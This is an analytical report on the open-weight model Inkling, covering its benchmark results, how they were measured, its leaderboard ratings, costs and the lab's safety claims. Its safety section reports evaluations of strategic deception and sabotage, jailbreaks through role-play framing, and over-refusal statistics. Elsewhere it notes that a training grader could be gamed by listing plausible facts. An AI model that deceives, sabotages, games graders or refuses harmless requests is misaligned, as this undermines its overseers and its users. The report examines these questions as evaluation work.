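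Kimi K2.6 scored higher overall, but Inkling beat it on two agentic tests, by 1238 to 1190 on GDPval-AA and by 23.7% to 20.6% on τ³-Banking. Those two tests gave Inkling an advantage of about 0.9 index points. Kimi's better results on Humanity's Last Exam (35.9%) and GPQA (91.1%) gave it an advantage of about 1.0 point, so its overall lead must come from the remaining tests. Terminal-Bench is the most likely source because it has the most weight of those tests, and Kimi also beat Inkling on it in the lab's own table.

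Inkling's win on GDPval-AA is more solid than its win on τ³-Banking. The τ³-Banking difference is about 15 of 485 attempts, the same as Inkling's deficit to GLM-5.2, and chance could easily produce it. The GDPval-AA lead is only 48 Elo points, and those ratings drift a little. Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1531 on 16 June and at 1514 a day later. A shift of that size would reduce Inkling's lead over Kimi by about a third.

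Inkling more clearly beat a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on GDPval-AA. Gemini scored 46 on the index, five points more than Inkling, but its GDPval-AA rating in the lab's model card is 962, which is 276 points below Inkling's and slightly below the human baseline of 1000. Gemini also trailed on τ³-Banking, with 16.5%. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing between the two for office tasks, at least if it trusted the AI judges.

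### Factual reliability

Artificial Analysis reported a net score of +2 for Inkling on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the score as follows:

Net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. Under the rules in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a partly correct answer or declining to answer earns nothing. The model cannot search the web and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong.

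Inkling answered 40.0% of the questions correctly and 37.9% incorrectly, and its score is the difference, 2.1. GLM-5.2 scored 4 with far fewer correct and incorrect answers. Nemotron scored −1, with about 22% correct and 23% incorrect. A model that declined every question would score 0, slightly below Inkling and slightly above Nemotron. Even so, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 scored above zero. By July 2026, the lab's model card listed Claude Fable 5 at 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.

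Artificial Analysis described Inkling as below the leading open-weight models on this test. Inkling did score below GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 (+6), but the model card lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at −10.

In *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, The Decoder highlighted the model's 63% hallucination rate and expected it to limit Inkling's use where accuracy matters. The rate excludes questions Inkling got right, so it does not mean 63% of its answers were false. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 51% of Inkling's were right, compared with 54% for GLM-5.2 and 49% for Nemotron. The three models were about equally accurate when they gave a definite answer, but Inkling gave one to 78% of the questions, while the other two each did so for less than half.

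That habit also raises Inkling's accuracy, because a model that answers more questions gets more right, partly through guesses that a more cautious model would withhold. The 15-point difference in accuracy between Inkling and GLM-5.2 therefore probably overstates Inkling's advantage in knowledge. The lab reports a smaller gap on another factual test, SimpleQA Verified, with 43.9% for Inkling and 38.1% for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that models found too easy, so the error rates it measured are higher than users would see on everyday questions.

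Whether Inkling is more reliable than Nemotron depends on how serious a mistake would be. The net score gives errors and correct answers equal weight. If errors counted more than about 1.2 times as much as correct answers, Nemotron would score higher, because it makes far fewer errors. Nemotron, the more cautious model, would be the better choice of the two for legal or medical work, where a confident mistake can do real damage. For brainstorming, or for work where someone checks every answer, Inkling's extra correct answers may be worth the errors.

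The three-point difference in net score is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the test. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found a standard deviation below 0.005, which is half a point on the −100 to 100 scale if the figure is a fraction. But Nvidia's own results for the compressed Nemotron, 24.6% accuracy and a 75.5% non-hallucination rate, give a net score of about +6, which would put it above Inkling.

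## What Thinking Machines reported and conceded

When it released Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The lab recommended it as a base for fine-tuning because it accepts text, images and audio, reasons efficiently and is available on Tinker. It had trained Inkling on many kinds of task instead of optimising for one, since customers would adapt the model to very different work. The lab also wanted audio and image input because it designed Inkling to do the background reasoning in a planned system that works with users by voice and video in real time.

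### The case for a base model

According to the launch post, even the best general models handle many real problems badly, and organisations can fix this by training a model on their own specialised knowledge. Axios described this as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest model than about having one they can customise.

To demonstrate customisation, the lab asked Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote a rule that gave an answer 10 points if it contained no "e" and 0 otherwise, then set up and ran the training on Tinker. The job took 96 training steps and about 27 minutes, and its log recorded an improvement. Inkling can evidently operate the lab's software and pick up a simple habit quickly. The lab could have tested whether it learns better than other models by fine-tuning Inkling and GLM-5.2 on the same data, but the launch post has no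 such comparison. Customisation, the lab's main selling point, is therefore supported by less evidence than its benchmark scores are.

Some outside commentators liked the argument more than the scores. The newsletter mtslive, in *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, called the benchmarks "waifish" but the direction promising. It pointed to a June paper by the lab and Bridgewater, in which a fine-tuned open model outperformed leading closed models at a tenth of the price. That result predates Inkling and supports fine-tuning in general. A company could also fine-tune GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the permissive MIT licence. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* made a more specific case for Inkling, calling it the first open model of about a trillion parameters to take in text, images and audio natively with a million-token context. Hugging Face was not a neutral judge, because it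 had worked with the lab on the launch.

In the same post, the lab previewed Inkling Small and credited the smaller model's nearly equal results to improvements in pretraining data and recipe. It thus in effect conceded that by July it knew how to pretrain a model better than it had pretrained Inkling. Inkling's weaker pretraining probably explains part of its shortfall against rivals of similar size.

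### Who measured what

The table shows the 15 capability tests for which Thinking Machines Lab's model card lists scores for Inkling, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The last column shows who measured Inkling's score.

| Test | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 40.1% | 26.6% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 46.0% | 54.7% | 37.4% | the lab |
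| AIME 2026 | 97.1% | 99.2% | 94.2% | the lab |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 89.5% | 86.7% | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6% | 80.0% | 70.7% | the lab |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.3% | 62.1% | 46.4% | the lab |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 82.7% | 56.4% | the lab |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 Elo | 1514 Elo | 1164 Elo | Artificial Analysis |
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 26.8% | 13.8% | Artificial Analysis |
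| MCP Atlas | 76.0% | 77.8% | 44.7% | the lab |
| Toolathlon Verified | 45.5% | 59.9% | 34.3% | the lab |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9% | 38.1% | 32.4% | the lab |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | 2.1 | 4.0 | −1.0 | Artificial Analysis |
| IFBench | 79.8% | 73.3% | 81.4% | the lab |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | 88.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | the lab |

GLM-5.2 beats Inkling on 13 of the 15 tests, and Inkling beats Nemotron on 14. This matches the order on the Intelligence Index but is only partly independent evidence, because five of the results are Artificial Analysis's own, and those five tests account for 64% of the index's weight.

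The lab itself ran Inkling on the other ten tests. For SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it used rival developers' reported scores for their own models where it could. Each developer can choose settings that suit its model, so these scores may be inflated for every model, though not equally. Both of Inkling's wins over GLM-5.2 come from tests the lab ran. Independent results support the SimpleQA Verified win, since Inkling also answered far more AA-Omniscience questions correctly than GLM-5.2 did. The July index has no such check on the IFBench win because Artificial Analysis had dropped that test in June.

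The lab's choice of tests doesn't look like an attempt to hide Inkling's weaknesses. Its table includes many tests that Inkling loses, and the lab later added Toolathlon, where Inkling trails GLM-5.2 by 14 points. The table does omit three of the index's tests, SciCode, AA-LCR and CritPt, and CritPt was the one where GLM-5.2 beat Inkling most lopsidedly.

### Reasoning and coding

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems a year across two papers. Inkling's score of 97.1% means it missed slightly less than one of the 30 problems on average. The other eight models in the lab's table score between 94.2% and 99.9%, so the test no longer separates strong models well.

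Humanity's Last Exam separates the models better. With tools, Inkling's score rises by about 16 points, to 46.0%, which narrows GLM-5.2's lead only slightly. Kimi K2.5, which generated some of Inkling's training examples, does about as well as Inkling without tools (29.4%) but gains more from them, reaching 50.2%.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which the model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Inkling's 77.6% is equivalent to 388 solved problems, 12 fewer than GLM-5.2. Inkling worked with only a command line. Vals AI measured a similar 75.5% on the subset it uses for its own index. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems, GLM-5.2's lead grows from 2.4 points to 7.8. A buyer who looked only at the older SWE-bench Verified would underestimate the gap between the two models on difficult programming work.

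### Terminal-Bench under three testers

Thinking Machines labels the Terminal-Bench row in its table "best harness", which for Inkling was an internal coding harness. The GLM-5.2 figure comes from Z.ai, which used Anthropic's Claude Code. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI ran both models in Terminus 2.

| Tester | Harness | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers themselves | Internal harness for Inkling, Claude Code for GLM-5.2 | 63.8% | 82.7% | 18.9 points |
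| Artificial Analysis | Terminus 2 | 55.1% | 78% | about 23 points |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 47.6% | 67.8% | 20.2 points |

Inkling's score varies by 16 points and GLM-5.2's by 15, but the gap between the two models stays near 20 points. If Artificial Analysis had used the developers' figures in its index, GLM-5.2's overall lead would have shrunk only from 10.3 points to 9.6.

The lead over Nemotron is much less stable. Inkling is 7.4 points ahead in the lab's table, but Vals AI measured Nemotron at 50.9%, 3.4 points above Inkling. Although chance could explain that deficit, the Vals AI results don't support the lab's claim of a clear lead.

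The harness alone does not account for these differences. Z.ai also tested GLM-5.2 in Terminus 2 and got 81.0%, which is 1.7 points below its Claude Code result but 13 points above the Vals AI result in the same harness. Vals AI ran Inkling through the lab's own service at the recommended effort of 0.99, so a low effort setting can't explain its lower figure. Time limits might explain it, because a model on a slow or busy service gets less done before the run stops.

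A developer's own harness does not always help its model. GPT-5.5 scored higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, but in Vals AI's tests it scored 57.3% with Codex and 76.4% with Terminus 2.

Publishing best-harness scores is defensible because customers can choose their software and may care most about what a model achieves with a good setup. But these scores reflect the quality of the harness as well as the model, and outsiders can't repeat a test that depends on an internal harness. The launch post mentions the internal harness in a footnote, but the lab left that note out of the model card, so someone who read only the card would not know that Inkling and GLM-5.2 had used different software.

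The card does follow another rule, which denies credit for copied work. Some Terminal-Bench solutions are on the internet, where a model with web search can find them, and the lab gave a score of zero to any attempt in which it found that Inkling had copied one. This may understate Inkling's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks unaided, but any copying the lab missed would inflate the score. The lab says only that few solutions were affected. Each of the 89 tasks is worth about 1.1 points, so a handful could matter in a close comparison, especially if rival developers applied no such rule to their own scores.

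The lab states this rule only for Terminal-Bench. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public too, so a model that can search the web could come across their answers. The lab doesn't explain in its notes how it handled that possibility in the scores with tools.

### Tools, facts and instructions

The lab wrote that Inkling "scores well among open-weights models on most agentic benchmarks". Its table supports a slightly weaker claim outside coding. Inkling ranks second of the six open-weight models listed on MCP Atlas, a test of calling outside software through a common connection standard. It ranks third on GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking and fourth on Toolathlon, which involves long tasks across several applications. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scores 77.1%, third of the four open-weight models with results.

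Inkling's biggest lead over Nemotron is 31 points, on MCP Atlas. Thinking Machines does not say who ran Nemotron on that test or in what setup, so the size of this lead is hard to judge.

To improve factual reliability, the lab used two automated graders in reinforcement learning. One compared each response with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A model can exploit such a checklist by listing many plausible facts, some of which may match, so the second grader searched the web and penalised claims that the results did not support.

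The lab also trained Inkling on short factual questions with rewards that make guessing unprofitable. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays off only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%. Thinking Machines has not published the penalty it used. The training did not make Inkling cautious on AA-Omniscience. One possible reason is that the lab also taught Inkling to offer a hedged best guess when unsure, and a grader may mark such a guess wrong despite the hedge.

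Forecasting gives a more favourable picture. The lab trained Inkling on real-world questions with known outcomes, using scoring rules that reward a model for stating its true degree of confidence. A common rule of this kind is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

On the forecasting test Prophet Arena, Inkling scored 0.1617, close to GPT-5.5 (0.1598) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.1594) and slightly better than Kimi K2.6 (0.1675). These are Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On ForecastBench without web search, where higher scores are better, Inkling tied with Gemini at 61.1, two points above GPT-5.5.

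These forecasting results are among the few that put Inkling level with leading closed models, and the Intelligence Index does not test forecasting. But they come from a different version than the one the lab released, so anyone who wants to rely on them would need to repeat the test on the public weights.

Inkling scores 79.8% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as rules about an answer's format. That is higher than every closed model in the table. Claude Fable 5, the top model on the Intelligence Index, has the lowest IFBench score of the nine, 63.5%. A model's IFBench score is weak evidence of its ability at harder work. On Global-MMLU-Lite, a test of general knowledge in several languages, Inkling is within half a point of GLM-5.2.

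The lab also trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that governments may censor. This may matter to some customers because Chinese models were used in its training. The lab reports that the software company Cognition tested Inkling for propaganda and censorship and found it strongly resistant to both, but the lab gives no score.

### Images and sound

The lab's table has no image or audio results for GLM-5.2 or Nemotron 3 Ultra, so the lab compared Inkling with other models on these tests. On MMMU Pro, which asks university-level questions about pictures and diagrams, Inkling scored 73.5%, behind Kimi K2.5 at 75.0% and Kimi K2.6 at 79.0%. On questions about scientific charts, it scored 78.1%, between the two Kimi models. So Inkling can read images competently, but customers who mainly need that could choose Kimi K2.6.

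Inkling stands out more clearly in audio, at least on Audio MC, where it scored 56.6%, more than twice as high as the open models Qwen3-Omni (24.3%) and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (23.2%). Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.8%. The lab ran the other models on this test itself because they were not on the official leaderboard, so the size of Inkling's lead needs outside confirmation. On MMAU, another audio test, the three open models scored within a point of each other. Inkling leads the other two by two to three points on VoiceBench, which grades answers by exact text match. The lab had added an instruction telling models to use the expected format.

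These results matter more than Inkling's place on the index to a company that wants to build a voice assistant on its own servers. They also fit the lab's claim that Inkling's value lies in its combination of abilities, since the open models that beat it on text have no audio scores in the table.

### Revisions to the table

The lab changed some of its figures after release. Seven of Inkling's scores in a copy of the model card from 15 July differ from those in the later version:

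| Test | 15 July copy | Later card |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1233 Elo | 1238 Elo |
| τ³-Banking | 22.3% | 23.7% |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| MMMU Pro | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| MCP Atlas | 74.1% | 76.0% |

By 17 July, the lab's Hugging Face page had the new figures for three of these tests and the old ones for the other four. Six of the seven changes are to scores on tests for which the lab relies on Artificial Analysis, so the lab was probably replacing early results with final ones. Two of those six scores went down. Excluding AA-Omniscience, the changes would raise Inkling's index score by only about 0.2 points.

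The MCP Atlas change is different because the lab ran that test itself. The lab gives no reason for the increase, and its launch post still has the older figure. Inkling's rank on the test is the same with either figure.

### The safety argument

Thinking Machines also argues in the model card that Inkling was safe to release. Before the launch, the lab and outside testers examined whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also tested versions with the model's refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without safeguards. The lab assessed agentic ability, strategic deception and potential for sabotage to gauge the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they can't stop it. It judged Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" in this area. Across all areas,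 it concluded that Inkling gives a would-be attacker no material help beyond what existing open-weight models offer.

The lab published scores for refusals but not for these dangerous abilities. FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses requests related to weapons and violence, and whether it still answers harmless requests that look similar. StrongREJECT uses plainly harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

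| Model | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

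Inkling has the best score of the open-weight models on the harmful FORTRESS requests, though it leads Nemotron by only 0.4 points. It has a clearer lead over Nemotron in answering the harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 does very well on one half of the test at the expense of the other. The models' StrongREJECT scores are nearly the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Inkling's 98.6% there but gets less than half of Inkling's score on the harmful FORTRESS requests, so a model can refuse blunt requests reliably and still comply with better-disguised ones. Thinking Machines concedes in the card that Inkling sometimes complies when a user frames a harmful request as role-play or asks indirectly.

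The lab's conclusion about uplift depends on marginal risk, the extra harm that a release makes possible. If an attacker can already download a more capable model, Inkling may add little. The benchmark table partly supports this, since GLM-5.2 was already public and beats Inkling on most tests. But a model that is weaker overall can be stronger in a particular field. For example, Inkling recalls more facts than GLM-5.2 on SimpleQA Verified, although DeepSeek V4 Pro recalls more than either. Only results on the dangerous tasks could show whether Inkling adds risk, and the card contains none. It also doesn't name the outside testers. Willison said the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

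Comparing Inkling with existing models also can't show that it is safe in absolute terms. If existing open models are dangerous, an equally dangerous one would still pass the lab's test. Each release can then become part of the baseline for the next, so total risk could grow through steps that each look small. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because the lab can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

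The lab advises developers not to rely on Inkling's refusals alone and to add filters such as Llama Guard, which checks a model's inputs and outputs. Such filters can protect the users of a company's chatbot, but they don't stop someone who runs the weights privately without them.

Fine-tuning is another problem because it can weaken a model's refusals or teach it new skills. Thinking Machines' tests with refusals suppressed address weakened refusals, but not necessarily new skills. The lab says it is still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety, so its published refusal scores apply to the original Inkling and may not hold for the customised versions it wants customers to build.

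## What blind votes and other evaluators found

In a blind vote, people compare two results without knowing which model made each, then pick the one they prefer. Two voting sites, Design Arena and Arena, ranked Inkling in July 2026, and the testing company Vals AI used its own set of tasks to score it. All three put GLM-5.2 ahead of Inkling, but their results were mixed on whether Inkling was the best American open-weight model.

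### Web apps on Design Arena

Design Arena's Agentic Web Dev leaderboard ranks models by the web apps they build. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, explains that the site gives every model the same isolated workspace, where it can edit files, run commands, search the web, use a database and publish the finished app. The site converts people's choices between apps into Elo-like ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit all the wins and losses at once.

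Inkling had a rating of 1257 after 1,152 comparisons. According to Sacra, a reliable rating needs around 200. The table compares some of the ratings in the lab's launch post, *Inkling*, with the same models' scores on the July index.

| Model | Design Arena rating | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1329 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1285 | 56 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1275 | 51 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1271 | 54 |
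| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1260 | 59 |
| Inkling | 1257 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1249 | 43 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1233 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1187 | 46 |

GLM-5.2's lead of 18 points translates into a very small advantage:

P(GLM-5.2 beats Inkling) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 0.53

Voters would be expected to prefer GLM-5.2's app in about 53 of 100 comparisons. On GDPval-AA, the office-work test with AI judges, GLM-5.2's 286-point lead implies that the judges would prefer its work in 84 of 100.

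Even the 18-point difference could be due to chance. With 1,152 independent comparisons, a rating has a margin of error of about 20 points either way at 95% confidence. The real margin is probably wider, because a single session on Design Arena produces several comparisons. The votes therefore don't show whether Inkling is better or worse than GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Inkling's lead over Kimi K2.5, which supplied some of its training examples and was rated 1185, is larger than the margin of error. At these ratings, Inkling should win about 60% of comparisons with that model.

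GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 points more than Inkling on the index but only three more on Design Arena, so building attractive web apps is a different skill from most of what the index tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beats Inkling on the index but trails it by 70 points on Design Arena, much as it did on GDPval-AA.

Thinking Machines chose to share this leaderboard, and labs are more likely to advertise results that flatter their models. The ratings it published include no other American open-weight model, so they can't show whether Inkling was first in the US. GLM-5.2 did better on a similar board run by Arena than its Design Arena rating would suggest. Willison noted in June that it ranked second there for web development, behind Claude Fable 5.

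### Arena's text leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, started at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Willison, users send a prompt to two randomly chosen anonymous models and pick the answer they like better. Most of its text battles are ordinary conversations that don't involve producing files or repairing software.

On 23 July, eight days after its release, Inkling had an Arena text rating of about 1447 ± 9 from 4,641 votes. It did better in coding than in creative writing. By late 2026, its rating was 1442 ± 4 from 50,718 votes, which is within the early margin of error. The table uses the later ratings, which have smaller margins for most models.

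| Open-weight model | Country | Text rating | Votes | Intelligence Index, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 1487 ± 4 | 41,402 | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | about 1475 ± 4 | 54,143 | 51 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 1461 ± 4 | 39,551 | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 1452 ± 7 | 6,130 | 29 |
| Inkling | US | 1442 ± 4 | 50,718 | 41 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 1426 ± 7 | 11,392 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 1352 ± 4 | 30,115 | 24 |

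The Chinese models keep their lead, but it is modest. GLM-5.2 would be expected to win about 55 of 100 comparisons with Inkling, and Kimi K3 about 56. Of the 18 open-weight entries that rank above Inkling on the full list, 17 come from Chinese labs. Some of the 18 are newer than July.

Google's Gemma 4 31B has about a thirtieth as many parameters as Inkling and scored 12 points lower on the index, but it leads Inkling by ten points on Arena. That lead is slightly larger than the combined margin of error of about eight points. In July, Inkling's margin of error was too wide to show which model was ahead. Either way, Arena's text votes don't support calling Inkling the leading American open-weight model. They do place it 16 points above Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it displaced on the index. That gap is more than chance would explain, but it means Inkling would win only about 52 of 100 comparisons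 with Nemotron.

### Why votes and graded tasks disagree

A voter judges what is visible in a minute or two, which for a web app is mostly the layout, the colours and whether the main buttons work. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skill behind such votes as making an appealing application that functions as the user intended. The requests also suit quick judgement. The largest groups of web-development prompts that Arena, then named LMArena, analysed in 2025 were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and copies of existing products (11.6%), according to its *WebDev Arena*. A fault in how an app stores data may not appear during a short trial, but an automatic test can check for it every time.

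Voters may favour written answers that are long, use headings and sound confident. Arena's main text ranking reduces the effect of length and formatting, and the site keeps a separate ranking without that correction. Style corrections can't account for false statements that voters don't notice, so the votes could favour a model like Inkling, which usually gives an answer even when it doesn't know.

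In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles between two models. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from its ratings, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The difficulty of the prompts probably matters more than any of these biases. Arena reported that the battles it created from existing chats had longer and harder prompts, with more coding, than its standard ones. If a prompt is easy, two good models both answer it well and the vote comes down to taste. Suppose GLM-5.2 beats Inkling 84% of the time on demanding requests, as its GDPval-AA rating implies, and voters choose at random on all the others. If one request in five is demanding, then:

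P(GLM-5.2 beats Inkling) = 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

A 57% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 48 rating points, though the lead on the demanding requests alone is 286. GLM-5.2's actual lead on Arena's text board, about 33 points, would fit if roughly one request in seven were demanding. Real prompts surely don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how a large difference in ability can produce only a small lead in a popular vote.

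Arena users keep writing new prompts, so a model gains less from having seen old test questions in training than it could on most of the index. People also judge the answers, while GDPval-AA uses language models as judges. Arena's text ratings may be the better guide for a company choosing a chatbot for the public, and Gemma, a far smaller model, does at least as well as Inkling on them.

### Longer jobs on Agent Arena

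If easy prompts explain Gemma's result, Inkling should rank above Gemma on longer tasks. Arena ranks models on such tasks in a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026. It uses sessions in which people ask a model to do work with tools, such as programming or financial analysis. By 13 August, it had data from almost 1.8 million sessions and 49 models (Arena, 2026).

Agent Arena looks for signs of success or failure in each session, such as complaints, retries and downloads of finished files, rather than asking users to choose between two answers. It then estimates how much the choice of model changes the outcome, much as a medical trial estimates the effect of a treatment. Arena calls the result "net improvement" and says the method separates the main model's contribution from that of other components, such as the harness or an image generator. A score of zero is roughly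 average, since the 18 models in the first published table average −0.4%.

On 20 July, Arena (2026) ranked Inkling 30th overall and ninth among open models. The post listed five signals:

| Signal | Inkling's rank | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Bash Recovery | 18 | +6.4% |
| Confirmed Task Success | 29 | −5.6% |
| Tool Hallucination | 35 | −0.9% |
| Steerability | 35 | −10.4% |
| Praise vs. Complaint | 38 | −18.0% |

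Inkling recovered well from errors on the command line but responded poorly to users' corrections, and users complained about it more than about most other models. The post also reported an overall net improvement of +9.6%, which is almost certainly a mistake. Four of the five signals are negative, and a score that high would have put Inkling close to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the leaders. On 18 August, Arena listed Inkling at −6.8%, 11th among open models, with Inkling Small just behind at −7.0%.

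Inkling's best signal was Bash Recovery, which at the time counted how many turns a model needed to recover after a failed command. The measure was flawed because it used only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so it gave models no credit for making no errors. Arena replaced it in October with one that counts failures per command. Arena had already revised Steerability in September because the old version rewarded models for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them.

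The order of the two American models reverses on Agent Arena, where Gemma 4 31B had −14.6% in June and Inkling had −6.8% in August. Stronger models joined between those dates, which should have pushed Gemma's score even lower. Nemotron 3 Ultra had been on the board since 12 June, and Arena's August post called Thinking Machines the top US lab for open, agentic AI. This is the best support outside the index for Inkling's first place in the US, and it applies to work with tools.

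The Chinese models still had an advantage. In June, GLM-5.1 scored +3.4%, Kimi K2.6 −0.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro −1.9%. Because the competition changed, those scores look somewhat better against Inkling's than they should. Inkling's rank among open models is not affected by comparing scores from different months. It ranked ninth, lower than the sixth place it held on the Intelligence Index at release.

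### Vals AI's results

Vals AI also ranked Inkling ninth among open-weight models, on a test that doesn't use votes. Its *Inkling* page gives a launch-day score of 34.1% on the Vals Index, 30th of 43 models overall. Vals AI used the settings Thinking Machines recommended, as it did on Terminal-Bench.

The Vals Index combines tests of coding and finance. Inkling scored 69.2% on CorpFin, which asks questions about long corporate finance documents, and 46.0% on Finance Agent, which gives the model an analyst's research tasks. It scored much lower, 13.3%, on Vibe Code Bench, where the model builds a web application and an automated agent uses a browser to test whether its functions work.

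Inkling was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on Design Arena, where people chose the web app they preferred, but it failed most of the checks when software tested what its web apps could do. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with voters overlooking many faults.

GLM-5.2 scored 65.0% on the Vals Index in June, ranking fifth of 30 models, according to Vals AI's *GLM 5.2*. That is 31 points above Inkling's score. If Vals AI changed its tests between the two dates, the change may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because Vals AI measured a 20-point gap on Terminal-Bench alone.

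Vals AI has since revised its tests, including Vibe Code Bench, which now counts a check as passed only if every step in it succeeds. Vals AI reports that this change lowered scores. Inkling later scored 29.0% on the Vals Index, ranking 41st of 42 models. Its best ranking was 29th of 110 on MedScribe, a test of medical documentation.

Vals AI's July results don't support Inkling's place as the best American model. Vals AI's launch note doesn't compare Inkling with Nemotron 3 Ultra on the full index, and Nemotron was slightly ahead in its Terminal-Bench runs. The evidence for Inkling over Nemotron outside the Artificial Analysis index therefore comes from Arena's users, who slightly preferred Inkling in conversation and ranked it higher on longer tasks.

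## What each point cost in tokens, money and hardware

Inkling generated about 25,000 output tokens per task on the July index, fewer than most of the open-weight models that outscored it. These include the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and customers pay for all of them. Artificial Analysis called Inkling token efficient compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The firm's June figures also include MiniMax-M3, which scored three points more than Inkling with slightly fewer tokens.

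| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 | $0.46 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 37,000 | $0.04 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 38,000 | $0.31 |
| Inkling | 41 | 25,000 | not given |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 26,000 | $0.25 |
| Inkling Small | 40 | 24,000 | not given |

The costs all date from June. GLM-5.1 scores close to Inkling and uses a similar number of tokens per task. Its successor, GLM-5.2, uses 17,000 more tokens per task, and according to Artificial Analysis, 37,000 of its 43,000 tokens are reasoning.

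### What the token count measures

Artificial Analysis calculates the 25,000 figure by weighting each test's token use by the test's share of the index, so one long office task counts for far more than one of the 6,000 short factual questions. In total, Inkling generated about 128 million tokens on roughly 9,000 tasks, an unweighted average of about 14,000 per task.

Inkling's advantage in token use varies a lot by test. On GDPval-AA, Inkling used 28,600 tokens per task and GLM-5.2 used 78,800, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). But Kimi K2.6 used only 25,300 there, so Kimi's higher token use on the index as a whole must come from other tests. On τ³-Banking, Inkling used 8,400 tokens, Kimi 10,800 and GLM-5.2 19,500.

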